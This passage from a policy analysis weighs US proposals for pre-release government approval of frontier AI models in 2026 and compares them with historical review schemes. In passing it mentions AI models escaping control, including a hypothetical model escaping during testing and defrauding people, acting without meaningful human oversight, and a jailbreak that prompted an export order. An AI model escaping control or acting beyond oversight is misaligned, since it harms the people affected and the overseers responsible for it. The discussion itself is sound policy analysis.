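On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a bill that covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to publish a report on each new model before or when they deployed it, but would not need approval. Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

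The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving help, not otherwise publicly available, with certain weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

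If this bill had been law in June, Commerce could still have acted against Fable 5 within days, because a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. But Commerce would have had to explain the order's basis and the conditions for lifting it, and to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first unless the danger was too urgent. The order would have expired after 45 days unless the Secretary made a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which would have allowed another 90 days. Officials would therefore have had to make a fresh finding after 135 days at most.

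Anthropic could also have demanded a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have had the burden of justifying the order, and then gone to federal court. It is hard to say who would have won. A single cyberattack could easily do $1 billion in damage, but officials would have had to show that Fable 5 gave attackers help they could not get elsewhere.

The July bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would largely block the approach Commerce used in June. Officials could still try to avoid the procedure by citing another reason, such as the risk that a foreign intelligence service would use the model.

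### The proposals on the table in December

By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and two stronger proposals had appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for Transformer. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which is a big change from the summer.

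| Proposal | Who tests models | Who can stop a model | Stronger state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Licensed private verifiers | A court, at an attorney general's request | Many suspended for three years | Discussion draft from June; its core became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Secretary, by temporary order | New state duties on the same subjects barred | Introduced July 23; since revised |
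| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | Federal government | Kept | No Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Federal government, whose approval is necessary before release | Kept | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Kept | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three current proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version put time limits on emergency orders and allowed appeals. The revision will be a real improvement on informal licensing only if it keeps similar protections.

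Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only bill that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. It would require developers of advanced models to get approval before every release, whether or not there is a sign of danger. They think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement on December 3. A licensing law needs a firm deadline for decisions and a way to appeal them more than an emergency law does, because under licensing an official can stop a model by not answering.

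The SAFE AI Act goes further in other ways. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

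Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the bill on November 19. Jacobs' office promised "strong government oversight and due process" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on January 1, 2027, they would start in July 2028. Until then, the Secretary might be able to halt a model before the government had finished the standards for judging it.

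Judging by its name, the AI Kill Switch Act belongs with the emergency powers. It was before Congress by August, and Conner described it and the FRONTIER Act as "early attempts" to deal with the problem. In mid-September, Republican senator John Kennedy was preparing a kill-switch bill, probably a separate one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). A kill switch is useful if a model turns out to be dangerous after release, but it does not settle who should examine the model beforehand.

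### Can Congress act in time?

Congress has written AI bills much faster than it has voted on them. According to the post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress on any subject. But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A week later, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that lawmakers had found little agreement on what to do.

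Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will control the new Congress, which may help because most of the sponsors are Democrats. But they would still need Trump to sign a law limiting his own officials, or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

While Congress debates, this objection is a convincing reason to continue early testing but a less convincing one to keep the rules secret. The White House could publish the August framework, set itself a deadline and explain its refusals without waiting for Congress.

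A shorter bill might also pass sooner. It could require officials to disclose any restriction, justify it within a fixed time and defend it in court, leaving liability and limits on AI research for later. Such a bill would not ensure that models are tested well, but it would address most of the complaints from Conner and Transformer.

### Weak tests with legal force

A statute can require a test that nobody yet knows how to run. The Washington Examiner article defends private verifiers partly by arguing that the necessary tests "don't exist yet". Khan similarly says there is no accepted way to measure two of the dangers in OpenAI's blueprint, loss of control and AI that improves itself. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, says in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

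The July FRONTIER Act shows how this could go wrong. Verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can. Two competent verifiers could study the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and a company would prefer to hire the more optimistic one.

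According to its summary, the bill lets a regulator raise the 10^26 threshold, but the summary doesn't mention a power to lower it. The regulator would need that power to keep up with more efficient training.

Leaving technical details to an agency helps, but rulemaking still takes time. Khan notes that before changing a binding rule, an agency normally has to publish the proposal, take comments and give its reasons. The July bill allows 180 days for its first set of rules, and developers can release several new models in that time. The delay is partly worth it because a company can prepare for a rule it has read. For sudden dangers, a law would still need an emergency power that does not depend on up-to-date tests.

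### Abuse under a statute

Passing a law does not guarantee fair decisions. The June export order rested on a statute that allows little court review. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under another statute, which an appeals court read in the government's favor. People who want release decisions put into law need to ask for specific protections, since a badly written statute could strengthen the government's position in court.

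The people who apply the law also need some independence. The July FRONTIER Act relies on a new Under Secretary of Commerce to write rules and license verifiers, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the position in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would choose this official and, unless the law protected against dismissal, could probably remove one who licensed an inconvenient verifier, much as the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days.

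Courts may be too slow to correct a mistaken order. A 90-day restriction could end before an appeals court ruled on it, and the model might be out of date by then. Disobeying the order during the case could cost up to $900 million over 90 days for a single continuing violation, because the July bill sets a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

A formal power could also make informal pressure more effective. If a Secretary who can shut down a model asks a company to wait two weeks, the company will probably agree, leaving no order for a court to review. The July bill would restrict officials' orders but not their requests. To cover requests like the one OpenAI received in June, a statute would have to make officials disclose them too, for example by telling Congress within a few days about every request to delay a model.

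## The case against requiring government permission

Some people think developers should release models when they choose and answer for the results afterward. Unlike those who want rules for release written into law, they would give officials no power to block a model, either formally or informally. Many of the protests against the June export order seemed to express this view, but some came from people who only wanted the government to use its power openly.

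### Speech, leverage and retaliation

Castro (2026) compares an AI model to a book in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Americans can publish a book without permission, and courts punish fraud or defamation afterward. Former national security officials do have to submit their books for review, and even that narrow process has produced years of disputes. The comparison is imperfect because a model with the right tools, unlike a book, can itself break into a computer network.

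Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute is more worried about retaliation. He argues that the FDA has sometimes put drugs through extra reviews for political reasons, and that an agency that approved AI models would probably punish companies it disliked. He thinks the risk is especially high for a product that can create expressive content. Castro asks readers to imagine the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic if the government could also have delayed every new model the company wanted to sell.

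Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, that officials could also use the power to extract concessions. A developer earns nothing from a new model until officials approve it. If waiting costs $100 million a week, the developer has a strong reason to grant a $5 million concession, even if it has nothing to do with safety. Loesel expects the demands to drift. Officials might begin by asking for guardrails against cyber weapons, and a later administration might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. He cites China's registration system as a precedent.

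A statute could list the conditions officials may impose, but it would not stop them from hinting at others. Loesel's argument therefore applies to formal as well as informal licensing, though nobody has shown that American officials have made such a demand.

### Security and competition

Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that government approval would make anyone much safer. Like Carpenter and Ezell, he thinks a model's risks are much harder to measure than a drug's. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), he notes that developers still cannot predict or eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, even with full access to their own models. He therefore sees no way for a government program to certify a model as safe, and he fears that a certificate would give the public false confidence.

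Lyons also expects approval to protect large companies from competitors. A review that costs $5 million is trivial for a company with billions in revenue but could put a startup out of business. Companies would also have to standardize their products to meet the requirements, leaving them fewer ways to compete. He writes that this is why economists were less surprised than most people when Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023.

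Lyons's main example works against part of his case. Anthropic discovered the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview through its own tests and held the model back without being required to. Lyons takes this as proof that companies can police themselves, but it also shows that tests can reveal a dangerous ability before release, even if no test can prove that a model is safe. His objection is therefore strong against requiring models to be "proven safe", as the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested in May, but weaker against a rule that lets officials stop a model only after a test has found a specific danger.

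### Critics who object only to secrecy

Some vocal critics of the June order would accept a government veto if the law set clear rules for it. *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic’s Latest AI Model*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, as saying the government must be able to block models "in extraordinary situations". He objected that the order was impulsive and might have reflected favoritism.

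Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, measures the order against principles that any fair legal system should follow. People should be able to learn the rules in time to obey them, but the public heard about this order from Anthropic, and hardly anyone had expected officials to use export controls. Officials should act only where they have clear authority, and their authority here was doubtful. They should also treat like cases alike, but the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that the jailbreak that prompted the order also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. A well-drafted licensing law could address all of these complaints.

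Londoño and the newsletter Out of Control, in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, both oppose FDA-style approval but consider the June order worse. The newsletter compares the order to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without explanation. Londoño notes that the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under the supervision of Congress. He wants a statute that covers only significant risks and limits what regulators can do, but he does not say whether it should let them block releases.

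Castro, Lyons and Loesel all wrote in May, before the order, and they were arguing against approval itself. Better procedure would not satisfy them.

### Lawsuits and stronger defenses

Castro would punish people who misuse AI and spend more on protecting computer systems. Hospitals and utilities were running insecure software long before frontier models existed, and better models have only made it easier to attack. He would also give CAISI more money to test models in cooperation with companies, and Loesel also supports voluntary testing there. But Castro warned in May that once the government had access to models, it might try to restrict them through its contracts with the developers. By late June OpenAI was waiting for consent under a program that was supposed to be voluntary, so supporters of early access would need a way to keep it from becoming a veto.

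Lyons relies more on negligence lawsuits. Each case would show which design choices cause injuries, and industry standards could develop from the results. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025) argues that courts should apply the same general rules to AI as to everything else, because special penalties would deter people from adopting AI.

Proving negligence may be hard when nobody can fully explain why a model did something. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), replies that courts do not always need an explanation. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer that someone was at fault.

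Opponents of licensing disagree about whether to trust the courts to handle harm from AI. An essay from the R Street Institute repeats an old charge that American injury lawsuits impose a "litigation tax" and fail to make products safer. Dean Ball makes a more specific objection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). He accepts that a developer should pay if its own model escapes during testing and defrauds people, but he would not make it pay for crimes its customers commit. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he expects AI to become as basic to the economy as phone service.

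Ball adds that lawyers tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese startup, ran partly on a model from Anthropic. If Manus had harmed someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, even if it had little to do with the harm. Lawsuits are also an inefficient way to compensate people. By common estimates, victims receive about half of the money American courts award in injury cases, compared with 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

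### Ball's private certifiers

Ball's own proposal is meant to prevent harm without giving a central agency control over releases. A legislature would create a commission to license private certifying bodies, which would have to show technical skill and independence from the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards. Developers could apply to the body of their choice for certification, and it would audit them every year.

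In return, a certified developer could not be sued for harm caused by customers who misused its models. It would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Ball would also consider limiting the protection to smaller harms, such as incidents with less than $500 million in property damage.

Developers might all pick the most lenient certifier, so Ball adds a collective penalty. If a certifier overlooks serious problems at one company, the commission can revoke the certifier's license, and all its clients lose their protection. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $10 million a year, and losing protection would cost the developer $400 million. The developer should avoid that certifier if its leniency raises the yearly chance of revocation by more than 2.5 percentage points. But the commission might not dare to revoke the license of a certifier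 that every leading developer used, because doing so would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

Ball prefers private bodies partly because they can pay more than the government and buy computing power faster. He says Congress tends to underfund even popular programs, such as export control enforcement. He also fears that a single regulator would attract lobbyists from every profession that AI threatens. Lawyers, for instance, might persuade it to require a licensed lawyer to check any legal work done by AI. He wants elected lawmakers to settle such disputes openly.

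Ball's June 2026 essay *What Should Be Done*, published in his own newsletter, keeps this structure but offers more ways to get companies to join. Certification could bring protection from lawsuits, or the government could buy models only from certified companies. Banks and insurers might refuse to deal with uncertified developers. Ball even allows that governments could require the largest developers to be certified. That would be formal licensing, since the law would forbid those developers to operate without permission, although they would not need approval for each model.

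Ball has an interest in the outcome because OpenAI, which would benefit greatly from protection against lawsuits over misuse, has hired him. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he will shape the company's policy on frontier AI and its internal governance. He was due to start on July 6 as head of a new Strategic Futures team, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). But Ball had published his proposal for this protection more than a year earlier, so the job does not explain why he supports it.

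### Why regulate the company and not the model

Ball wants auditors to examine the developer as an organization. His most practical reason is that it is hard to say what counts as one model. Developers already adjust their models almost weekly, and future models may keep learning while people use them, which would give each user a slightly different version. A rule that required permission for each new model would need to define "new", and a poor definition could outlaw useful techniques.

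Deciding which models are powerful enough to regulate is just as hard. Computing thresholds go out of date, and even measuring the computing is difficult, as Ball and Ramakrishnan explain. Regulators must decide whether to count repeated work twice when a developer restarts a failed training run from an earlier point, and whether to include the computing used to generate artificial training data. States could decide differently, so the same model might need permission in one state but not in another.

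Some dangers don't come from the properties of any single model. A spy might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep models under control. Two models can also be more dangerous when used together. One might be good at carrying out long plans but know nothing about biological weapons, while a weaker one has that knowledge. A reviewer who tested them separately could miss the danger.

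The policy researcher Helen Toner, quoted by the advocacy group Encode, says many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Barriers to release would not reduce those risks, and would delay outside experts' study of the models. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* attributes several of 2026's hacking incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, to unreleased models, so requiring approval before release would not have prevented them.

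Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators watch the whole bank because its failure can make a safe account risky overnight, whereas a pill does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. As an example, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. That threshold would spare startups, which would answer Lyons's point about competition, at least while dangerous models remain that expensive to develop.

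A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting itself into smaller firms, but courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one. The paper raises a more serious concern, that smaller developers will eventually produce dangerous models too. It acknowledges having no very good answer and recommends spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

### Auditors who check a company against its own rules

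In Ball's 2025 paper, the private bodies write the standards. The June essay instead starts with developers' own safety frameworks, and auditors would mainly check whether each company follows its framework. One criticism, which Ball calls legitimate, is that a company could then pass an audit by promising very little.

He answers that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard and that the developers are best placed to attempt one. Auditors working inside several companies would learn which precautions work, and after a few years they or a government agency could write common standards.

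That is a reasonable way to learn, but a poor basis for protecting developers from lawsuits. A developer could follow its own weak framework, earn its certificate and then be immune when a customer used its model to hurt people. Without that immunity, a court would ask whether the developer's precautions were reasonable. Legislators could avoid this problem by withholding the protection until common standards exist, or by letting auditors reject weak frameworks.

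Commenting on a bill with similar private verifiers, the Cato Institute warns of the opposite risk, that aggressive audits under "voluntary" standards could push developers to block lawful speech. It suggests that the law require standards to be neutral toward a model's viewpoint and cover only a short list of catastrophic harms.

### Harms that nobody can undo

In discussing OpenAI's blueprint, Khan noted that a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. No company could afford to compensate the families of everyone who died in an epidemic.

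In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, the Yale law professor who wrote with Ball in 2025, analyzes how this affects a company's incentives. Suppose a developer can release a model cautiously, with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, or more profitably, with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. The more profitable release adds $40 billion to the expected harm. But a developer worth $800 billion can lose no more than that in either case. Under strict liability, where a company pays even if it was careful, its expected loss is $8 billion either way, so it has no financial reason to be cautious.

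Negligence law works somewhat better because a careful company might persuade a jury that it should not have to pay. But both rules discourage companies from looking for dangers in their models. A developer that tests whether its model can help build a weapon creates documents that a victim's lawyer could later use to show that the developer knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society depends on developers to discover these risks.

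In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that injury law was the best way to regulate AI. He has changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging, and he wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks under independent supervision. The supervisors could be private firms, so his conclusion is compatible with the compulsory version of Ball's plan, but it is much harder to reconcile with relying on lawsuits alone.

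Castro answers that foreign developers will release similar models anyway, so holding back American ones would achieve little. That depends on how long the foreign developers take. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic whom Ramakrishnan quotes, predicted in April that Chinese open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's hacking abilities within a year and a half. Even a few months would give defenders time to repair software, as Castro wants them to, but there may be no equivalent of a software patch for biological weapons.

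Ball told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that AI-assisted bioweapon research is obviously a threat, although he also thinks democratic government is "meant to be reactive". He would rely on audits to prevent harm, let national security agencies keep testing models, and have the government screen orders for synthetic DNA and watch for outbreaks. But he argues that developers can improve their safeguards only by seeing how large numbers of people use a model, and that restricting the best models to a few powerful institutions is dangerous in itself.

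These answers leave a gap in the voluntary version of Ball's plan. A reckless developer could decline certification, and the threat of lawsuits would do little to restrain it if the possible damage far exceeded its assets. Compulsory certification would close the gap, but then Ball would be arguing only against requiring permission for each model, not against requiring permission in general.

### Evidence that would change minds

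A rule requiring permission is worth having if

q × d × s × H > C

Here q is the chance that a release would cause a catastrophe, d is the chance that reviewers would detect the danger and block the release, and H is the harm the catastrophe would do. s is the share of that harm that blocking the release would prevent, which is low if attackers can easily get a similar model elsewhere. C is the burden of reviewing each model, including delays and abuses of the reviewers' power.

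Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. If reviewers would catch 30% of such dangers and stopping a release would prevent half the harm, review is worth $150 million per model, too little to justify a cost of $200 million. If reviewers caught 60%, review would be worth $300 million and would justify that cost. Lyons in effect thinks d, the share of dangers reviewers catch, is low, and Castro thinks s, the share of harm prevented by stopping a release, is low. Loesel and Londoño think C, the cost of review, is much larger than the cost of waiting.

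Lyons should reconsider if government testers repeatedly found serious dangers that developers had missed. Britain's testers have already found vulnerabilities in leading American models, but they did so without the power to block a release. The best evidence for a veto would be a case in which a developer released a model despite a clear, specific warning, and the model caused the harm the testers had described. The refusal to pause Fable 5 is not such a case, because Anthropic says officials had assured it that the model was safe.

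People who favor requiring permission would have reason to reconsider if equally capable open-weight models keep appearing within weeks of a blocked release, or if refusals turn out to depend more on a company's politics than on its test results. Congress could make this easier to judge by including a testable hypothesis, data collection and an expiry date in any licensing law. According to an article in Lawfare, lawmakers call policies experiments without including any of these.

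Outsiders could detect one way Ball's plan might fail, because developers publish versions of their safety frameworks. If auditors certified every company for two years while those frameworks grew weaker, private certification would be protecting only the companies.

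## Whether informal approval has worked in other cases

Governments used informal approval long before frontier AI. The United States reviewed genetically engineered foods and cryptography papers for years without a law requiring anyone to take part. China's review of AI services is compulsory, while the promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 gave officials no veto. All four cases can be compared by who took part, whether reviewers found or prevented anything, whether they treated everyone alike, and whether the scheme lasted or turned into law.

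### Genetically engineered foods

Since 1992 the FDA has asked developers of genetically engineered crops to consult it before selling food from those crops, although no law requires this. The industry wanted this oversight. *Genetically Modified Foods* (2002), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that companies recognized in the early 1990s that public confidence in the foods would depend on it.

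The developer and the FDA usually begin by discussing what safety data the food needs. The developer runs the tests and submits a summary. A team that generally includes a molecular biologist, a chemist, a toxicologist and a nutritionist reads the whole file, and every member must agree with the conclusion. The FDA then tells the developer by letter that it has no further questions and that the developer remains legally responsible for the food. In 2002 officials said the process generally took 18 months to 3 years.

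Almost every developer seems to take part in the FDA's voluntary consultations on biotech foods. The food retailers' association FMI (2001) reported that the FDA believed all the biotech foods then on sale had been through a consultation, and FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* still describes participation as routine. The agency had handled 184 consultations by April 2019, according to Daily Intake's *FDA encourages participation in voluntary plant biotechnology consultation program* (2019). That is about seven a year since it completed the first in 1994.

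Companies have good reasons to consult the FDA. The law requires FDA approval before sale if a new plant contains an added substance that is not generally recognized as safe, according to ASTA (2026), the seed industry's association. A developer that skips the consultation risks the FDA deciding that its plant needed approval. The letter also helps to sell the product. Cochran, in *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods*, describes a completed consultation as a credential showing that the developer met the "prevailing standard of care". Ropes & Gray expects government reviews of AI to become similarly important in negligence cases.

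The FDA's reviewers did catch mistakes. The developer of a slow-ripening tomato had assumed that only a certain segment of DNA entered the plant. The FDA asked for proof, and the company ran tests and found additional DNA, which led to a more thorough safety analysis. In another case, the FDA doubted a company's measurements of tomatine, a natural toxin in tomatoes, and the company had to find a laboratory with a better method. FDA officials told GAO that companies had always supplied the extra data the agency needed.

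*Holes in the Biotech Safety Net*, Gurian-Sherman's study for the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, contradicts the officials. He examined 14 of the first 53 consultation files. The FDA had asked for more data in six, and in three of those the developer did not provide it. One company replied that the figures would not "significantly enhance the data set". Three files also contained obvious errors that the FDA had missed. Gurian-Sherman quotes the correspondence, so his account is more convincing than the officials' general assurance. But there were only three refusals, and two concerned the nutritional value of cattle feed.

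In one of these cases, the FDA wrote that it had no further questions about the corn's grain, but its letter did not cover the leaves and stalks that cattle eat. It could not demand the missing data unless it treated the corn as a food additive. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which must approve the pesticides that some engineered crops produce, often requires additional data. The two agencies review many of the same crops, so comparing them is fairly clean, and it suggests that legal power matters most when the developer and the reviewer disagree about what to test.

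Gurian-Sherman accepted that the engineered foods on the market appeared safe to eat, but the crops themselves may explain that more than the review does. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008) records six occasions when unauthorized engineered crops got into food, animal feed, or crops grown for either. There is no evidence that they affected anyone's health, but several countries refused American rice after traces of one unauthorized variety were found in 2006. A consultation would not normally prevent such a leak, because it takes place when a developer is preparing to sell a food, and crops can escape earlier, during field trials. Reviews of AI models before release have the same gap, since unreleased models caused several of the hacking incidents in 2026.

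The FDA gives every developer the same published guidance and keeps a public list of completed consultations. A company can skip the first stage if its product is much like an earlier one, and that difference in treatment is obviously justified. Outsiders cannot easily check whether other differences are. GAO read the FDA's memos on all 50 foods evaluated by April 2002 and found that they did not clearly explain the scientific reasons for the FDA's decisions. The agency also did not check companies' raw data. It relied partly on competitors, who often requested one another's files under the Freedom of Information Act and would have been quick to report a problem.

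The consultations never became compulsory. The FDA's *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001) proposed requiring developers to notify the agency at least 120 days before selling a new food. Seven years later the proposal was still not final, and officials told GAO it might no longer be needed because the voluntary process was working well. BIO (2017), the biotechnology industry's association, did not find the FDA's requests for information unduly burdensome. In 2024 the agency extended the voluntary approach by offering meetings to developers of genome-edited plants.

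Supporters of informal licensing can fairly cite this scheme as a voluntary review that has lasted three decades. But its apparent success removed the pressure to write a law, which should worry people who accept informal licensing only as a stopgap.

### Cryptography papers

The NSA began reviewing cryptography papers after other kinds of pressure had failed. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to an engineering society, warning that presenting papers on encryption at a symposium might break arms export law. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied that the agency was behind the letter, and the researchers presented the papers anyway. The government also imposed secrecy orders on two inventions but lifted them in 1978 after protests, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). Inman had also wanted a law to restrict cryptographic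 research, but an internal NSA history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) describes the bill as "dead on arrival".

A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel then designed a voluntary scheme. The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. They also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system.

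Under the scheme, authors sent papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals, and the agency explained any objections as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. An author who lost could still lawfully publish. The AI developers that officials asked to hold back models in 2026 had no such committee.

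By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 cryptography papers, a sizable share for a field that published fewer than 100 a year at the time. It thought two had implications for national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that by 1989 the agency was approving about 93% of the papers it received.

Not everyone took part, though, and a single gap could defeat the purpose. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through and do serious damage. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by one of its scientists, Ralph Merkle. People close to the company told John Gilmore, a consultant, that the NSA had asked it to. Gilmore got a copy from a reviewer and sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network. He could not face criminal charges for doing so.

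The episode also raises doubts about equal treatment. Gilmore had heard that Xerox feared losing business with the NSA, a concern a university mathematician would not have had. Xerox insisted it had made an ordinary business decision. Outsiders had to choose between the company's public explanation and reports of pressure, much as they did with OpenAI in June 2026.

The review lasted about ten years and never became law. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. George Davida, the study group's only dissenter, had feared that it would become compulsory, but it never did.

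Inman later concluded that the danger had been smaller than he had feared, because few people outside governments bought strong encryption. He said that if he could decide again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make their systems available to protect companies' information. During the decade that reviewers spent guarding against the danger he had feared, the greater danger of poorly protected computers grew.

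### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 the NSA was again in a dispute about cryptography research. The *New York Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on December 3 that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their work on the subject (summarized in Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.

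In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explain that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

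The statement does not mention a request to pause or announce a pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That reads like a polite refusal, although a company could hold that view and still have paused for a while.

Other accounts do not settle the matter. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration did ask the labs to pause, but that it is unclear whether all of them did. Two days later, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

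The early reporting appears to have worked well. Officials learned of the weaknesses before the public did, and on December 2 the NSA urged an immediate move to newer standards that do not have them. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The companies had to inform the government for all this to happen, but the government did not need a veto.

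A pause would go further than the review of the 1980s, which concerned whether to publish results and left scientists free to do the research. Executive Order 14409 also dealt with release and access. If the *Times* is right, officials have started making informal requests about research itself.

VandeHei also makes the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He names neither the models nor his sources, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If it is true, officials have rejected models more often than the public record suggests.

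### China's registration system

In 2022, China's government began to require platforms that could influence public opinion to register their algorithms, a duty that regulators later turned into a veto. As written, the rule was close to a notification requirement. A company had to file its details within ten working days of launching a service. If the documents were complete, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had 30 working days to record them and issue a registration number.

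Rules that took effect in August 2023 applied this registration to generative AI services for the public and added a security assessment. Companies found they had to pass both before launching. According to Loesel, a model's answers had to fit what the government calls "core socialist values". Loesel opposes licensing, but Chinese companies have described similar experiences. An employee of one in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed at first for unclear reasons and the whole process took months.

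Chinese regulators had been approving services for half a year before detailed criteria were published. In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee released a document that asks companies to test their models on at least 2,000 questions. A model should also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it is not supposed to answer.

The regulator announced that 302 services had completed registration by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, or about 20 a month. Many products can therefore reach the market even when a regulator has a veto, although most of these services were far from frontier models. The regulator has not published average waiting times. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on August 31, more than five months later. The new rules had taken effect only 16 days before that opening, so it is hard to tell how much of the wait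 was due to the review.

The system has lasted because companies had no choice about taking part. It has probably stopped models from giving many answers that the government dislikes. There is much less evidence that it has prevented cyberattacks or other physical and financial harm. The regulator lists the services it has registered but not those it has turned away, so outsiders cannot tell whether it treats similar models alike.

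The Chinese case supports critics who expect a review's purpose to drift. It is weaker evidence that informality causes the drift, because China's government controlled online speech long before it registered chatbots, and it would probably have used a licensing statute for the same purpose.

### Promises without a veto

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect their trained parameters (weights) from theft and report publicly on what the models could do.

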